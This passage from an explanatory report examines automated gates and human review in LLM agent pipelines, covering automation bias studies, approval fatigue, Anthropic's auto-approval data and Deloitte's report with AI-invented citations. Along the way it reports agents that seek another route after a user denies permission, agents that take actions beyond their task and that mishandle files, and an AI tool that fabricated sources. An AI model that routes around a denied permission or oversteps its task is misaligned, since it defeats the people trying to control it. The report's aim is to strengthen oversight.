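Developers can also have several models answer the same question and then choose among the answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no vote or other selection method can succeed when every model is wrong. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, which limits any such method to about 95% accuracy. Those 17 joint failures are more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Low correlations between pairs can therefore lead developers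 to underestimate how often a large group of models will all fail together.

### What gates cost

Checks run by simple programs add hardly any delay. The three gates that Singh and Pawar used took about 0.9 seconds in total, mostly because of built-in pauses, while each agent took three to five seconds. Only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a false alarm.

Reports were less internally consistent with gates, scoring 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.16 without any check and 4.44 with the check at the end. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the gate suppressed a wrong figure but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap. The score also understates the gates' benefit, because the model that gave it did not know the true figures and could rate a fluent report with a wrong number above an accurate one with a gap. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent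 the correct value instead of a note about the error.

Using a model as the gate costs far more. In the four-stage example with a gate after every stage, there are 4.6 stage runs and 4.6 checks in total. If a check costs as much as a stage, the chain costs 2.3 times as much as it would without gates, compared with 1.14 times if the checks are practically free. If a check also takes as long as a stage, the delay grows in the same proportion, because the next stage has to wait for the result. A developer can let the next stage start before the check finishes, but must discard its work if the gate rejects the input.

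Iyengar compared several fixed rules for dividing a budget between better stages, more attempts and more checks, including always using the strongest model and always asking more judges. On mathematics, science and programming tasks, each rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points of accuracy in some setting. A method that first measured the models and checkers on a small set of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice. The furniture company could build a similar set by having someone listen to a hundred recorded calls and mark which offers are wrong. It could then run the gates on those offers to estimate the gates' catch and false-alarm rates. At an error rate of 10%, however, the estimated catch rate would be based on only about ten wrong offers.

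## Human checkpoints

A *human checkpoint* is a point where the chain pauses for a person to review or approve an output. People are slower and more expensive than automated gates, and they miss many errors. But they may know things that were not given to any stage of the chain.

### What a person can add

The salesperson who took the call at the furniture company can correct "Customer wants 50 desks" in seconds, because they heard the customer say fifteen. A colleague who reviews the finished offer the next day sees fifty desks at €400, a correct total and a transcript that supports both. Unless the colleague notices the remark about fifteen employees or plays the recording, the error will stay in the offer, which will now also have a person's approval.

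A person may also know what the work is for. The manager knows that the shop should subtract vouchers after tax, even if the specification differs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

A person can have the authority to cancel the offer or call the customer, but the software has to enforce that decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. Rejecting one action may therefore not end the attempt.

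### How many errors people catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

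| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without such a targeted check. Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not show this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund did.

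Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is correct. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose.

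Doctors missed even more in a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct it adequately, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

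Wrong advice can also make people do worse than they would alone, because they trust it over their own judgment. Researchers call this *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations on six cases, and the other half saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors account for the whole difference, accuracy on the three affected cases was about 28 points lower.

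Experience only partly protects human reviewers from accepting an AI system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

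According to the same review, fluent, confident wording plausibly makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly. Readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments rated texts from the end of a chain as more credible, but those ratings measure impressions, not whether readers detected errors. The effect of difficulty is better supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

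However, human review can work well. *For the record*, a paper reviewing speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. No other model had rewritten those notes, so misheard words may still have looked odd enough to notice.

### When approval becomes routine

Many agents ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after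 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers rejected only six, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing individual approvals with the automated check. Willison, a software developer who agrees that constant approval requests are unsafe, points out that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

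People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the software asked participants about each action, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%) and rejected the rest. The experiment used seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, and people probably look more closely when problems are frequent. In the first 94 valid sessions, participants who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked each time.

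Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, reviewers of reliable chains are likely to be less attentive because they rarely see a failure.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that mishandled files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

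### How companies use review

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of 60 deployed agent systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Of 31 systems, 74% relied on people to evaluate the output. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some sent results with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. In another system, an agent recommends a fix for a technical fault and engineers carry it out.

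In Anthropic's February data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

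Anthropic also looked at almost a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them overall, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews that took place later in customers' systems. In August 2026, the company made automated approval the default in Claude Code for several paid plans.

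Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. These developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

It is less clear how well review works in everyday use. *From authoring to editing* reports that studies of AI-written medical notes in hospitals measure time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

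### A government report with invented sources

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed an Australian system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The firm's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge.

Deloitte explained the citation errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, the team used AI tools to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format a source list and draft citations. Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the tools had produced faulty citations. Staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte did not say in the letter which step produced the invented quotation.

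The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also checked the report. Emails it released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" three days before the final version. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Like many of the programmers' checks, this one found real faults but could not show whether a source existed.

A welfare academic noticed the errors after publication and alerted a journalist. In a query released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the journalist wrote that the supposed author of two of the books had confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages. Officials then checked each reference and found more mistakes, such as a Senate report credited to the wrong committee.

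Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. Deloitte (2025) accepted in its apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to Finance Department figures in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

### An early check or a late one

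A review is worth its cost if

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose a wrong offer costs the furniture company €300 on average and a reviewer's time costs €0.60 a minute. The speech model gets the quantity wrong in 4% of calls, and later stages add an error, such as an invented delivery date, to another 3% of offers. The table compares two checks, using hypothetical catch rates.

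| Check | Wrong quantities caught | Later errors caught | Loss avoided per call | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson reads the summary after the call (1 minute) | 80% | None | €9.60 | €0.60 | €9.00 |
| Colleague reads the finished offer (5 minutes) | 10% | 60% | €6.60 | €3.00 | €3.60 |
| Both | 82% | 60% | €15.24 | €3.60 | €11.64 |

The early check gains more mainly because the salesperson does it. If the colleague read the summary instead, and again caught only 10% of the wrong quantities, the net gain would fall from €9.00 to €0.60. Asking the salesperson while they still remember the call therefore matters more than adding a review early in the chain. Singh and Pawar's automated gates, by contrast, had reference values at every stage.

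The late check adds €2.64 of value per call here because it can catch errors made after the salesperson read the summary. If later stages made errors in only 1% of offers, it would avoid another €2.04 in losses but cost €3.00. At the same error rate, it would still be worthwhile for large orders, where a mistake might cost €3,000 and the check would avoid €20.40 in losses. The company could have the salesperson check every summary and the colleague read only the offers where a mistake would cost the most.

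### What to send and what to show

Irreversible actions, such as emailing an offer, paying a supplier or deleting a customer record, are good candidates for human review. They may also be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its February sample were irreversible.

Disagreement between models is another useful signal. If one speech model writes "fifty" and another writes "fifteen", a person should listen to the recording. Agreement is less informative because models often make the same mistakes. A person should also check statements that have no source, such as a delivery date that does not appear in the transcript.

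The reviewer needs enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in deployed tools show only a raw command on one line, while previews of changes and summaries of plans give more information. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those plan rejections are probably matters of preference, but the rejections still suggest that people consider the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that a request also show whether the user can reverse the action.

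For the furniture company's offer, a reviewer's screen could show three things:

| Information | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Source passage | "... we would need fifty desks ...", with a button that plays this part of the recording |
| Changes | "Delivery within two weeks" is in the offer but not in the summary |
| Open doubts | The speech model rated "fifteen" almost as likely, and the customer mentioned fifteen employees |

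With this screen, even a colleague who was not on the call could find the error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares published results on medical texts and offers some support for showing the source. Clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4% of omissions, while the physicians in Biro's study found about a quarter to a third. The two studies used different tasks, so the source may explain only part of the gap.

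A model's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for the source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Does review cancel the savings?

Careful review can take as long as doing the work by hand. Researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

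Reviewing only some of the outputs can preserve much of the time saved. Suppose an employee needs 15 minutes to write an offer by hand and 12 minutes to check one thoroughly against the recording. As before, 7% of the chain's offers are wrong, and a thorough check catches 80% of the errors. Simple rules flag offers for reasons such as a large order or a missing source. The flagged offers make up a fifth of the total and contain 70% of the errors. The employee checks all of these and a random 5% of the rest.

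| Review | Average review time per offer | Time saved compared with writing by hand | Wrong offers sent per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.0 |
| Every offer | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.4 |
| Flagged offers and a random sample | 2.9 minutes | 12.1 minutes | 3.0 |

Selective review keeps about 80% of the time saved but lets through twice as many errors as full review. If a wrong offer costs €300, checking every offer would avoid another €4.79 in losses per offer but add €5.47 in time costs. Full review is better if a wrong offer costs more than about €343.

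This result depends on how many errors the rules flag, which the random sample is meant to test. With 1,000 offers a month, the employee would check 40 unflagged ones, of which only about one would be wrong, so the company would need many months of samples for a reliable estimate.

A random sample can also find kinds of error that the rules never flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The AI could not detect some types of error. Even when it flagged every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if reviewers checked just the flagged cases, compared with 27 if ordinary review also covered unflagged cases. Similarly, a random check against the recording could catch a misheard quantity that none of the furniture company's rules had flagged.
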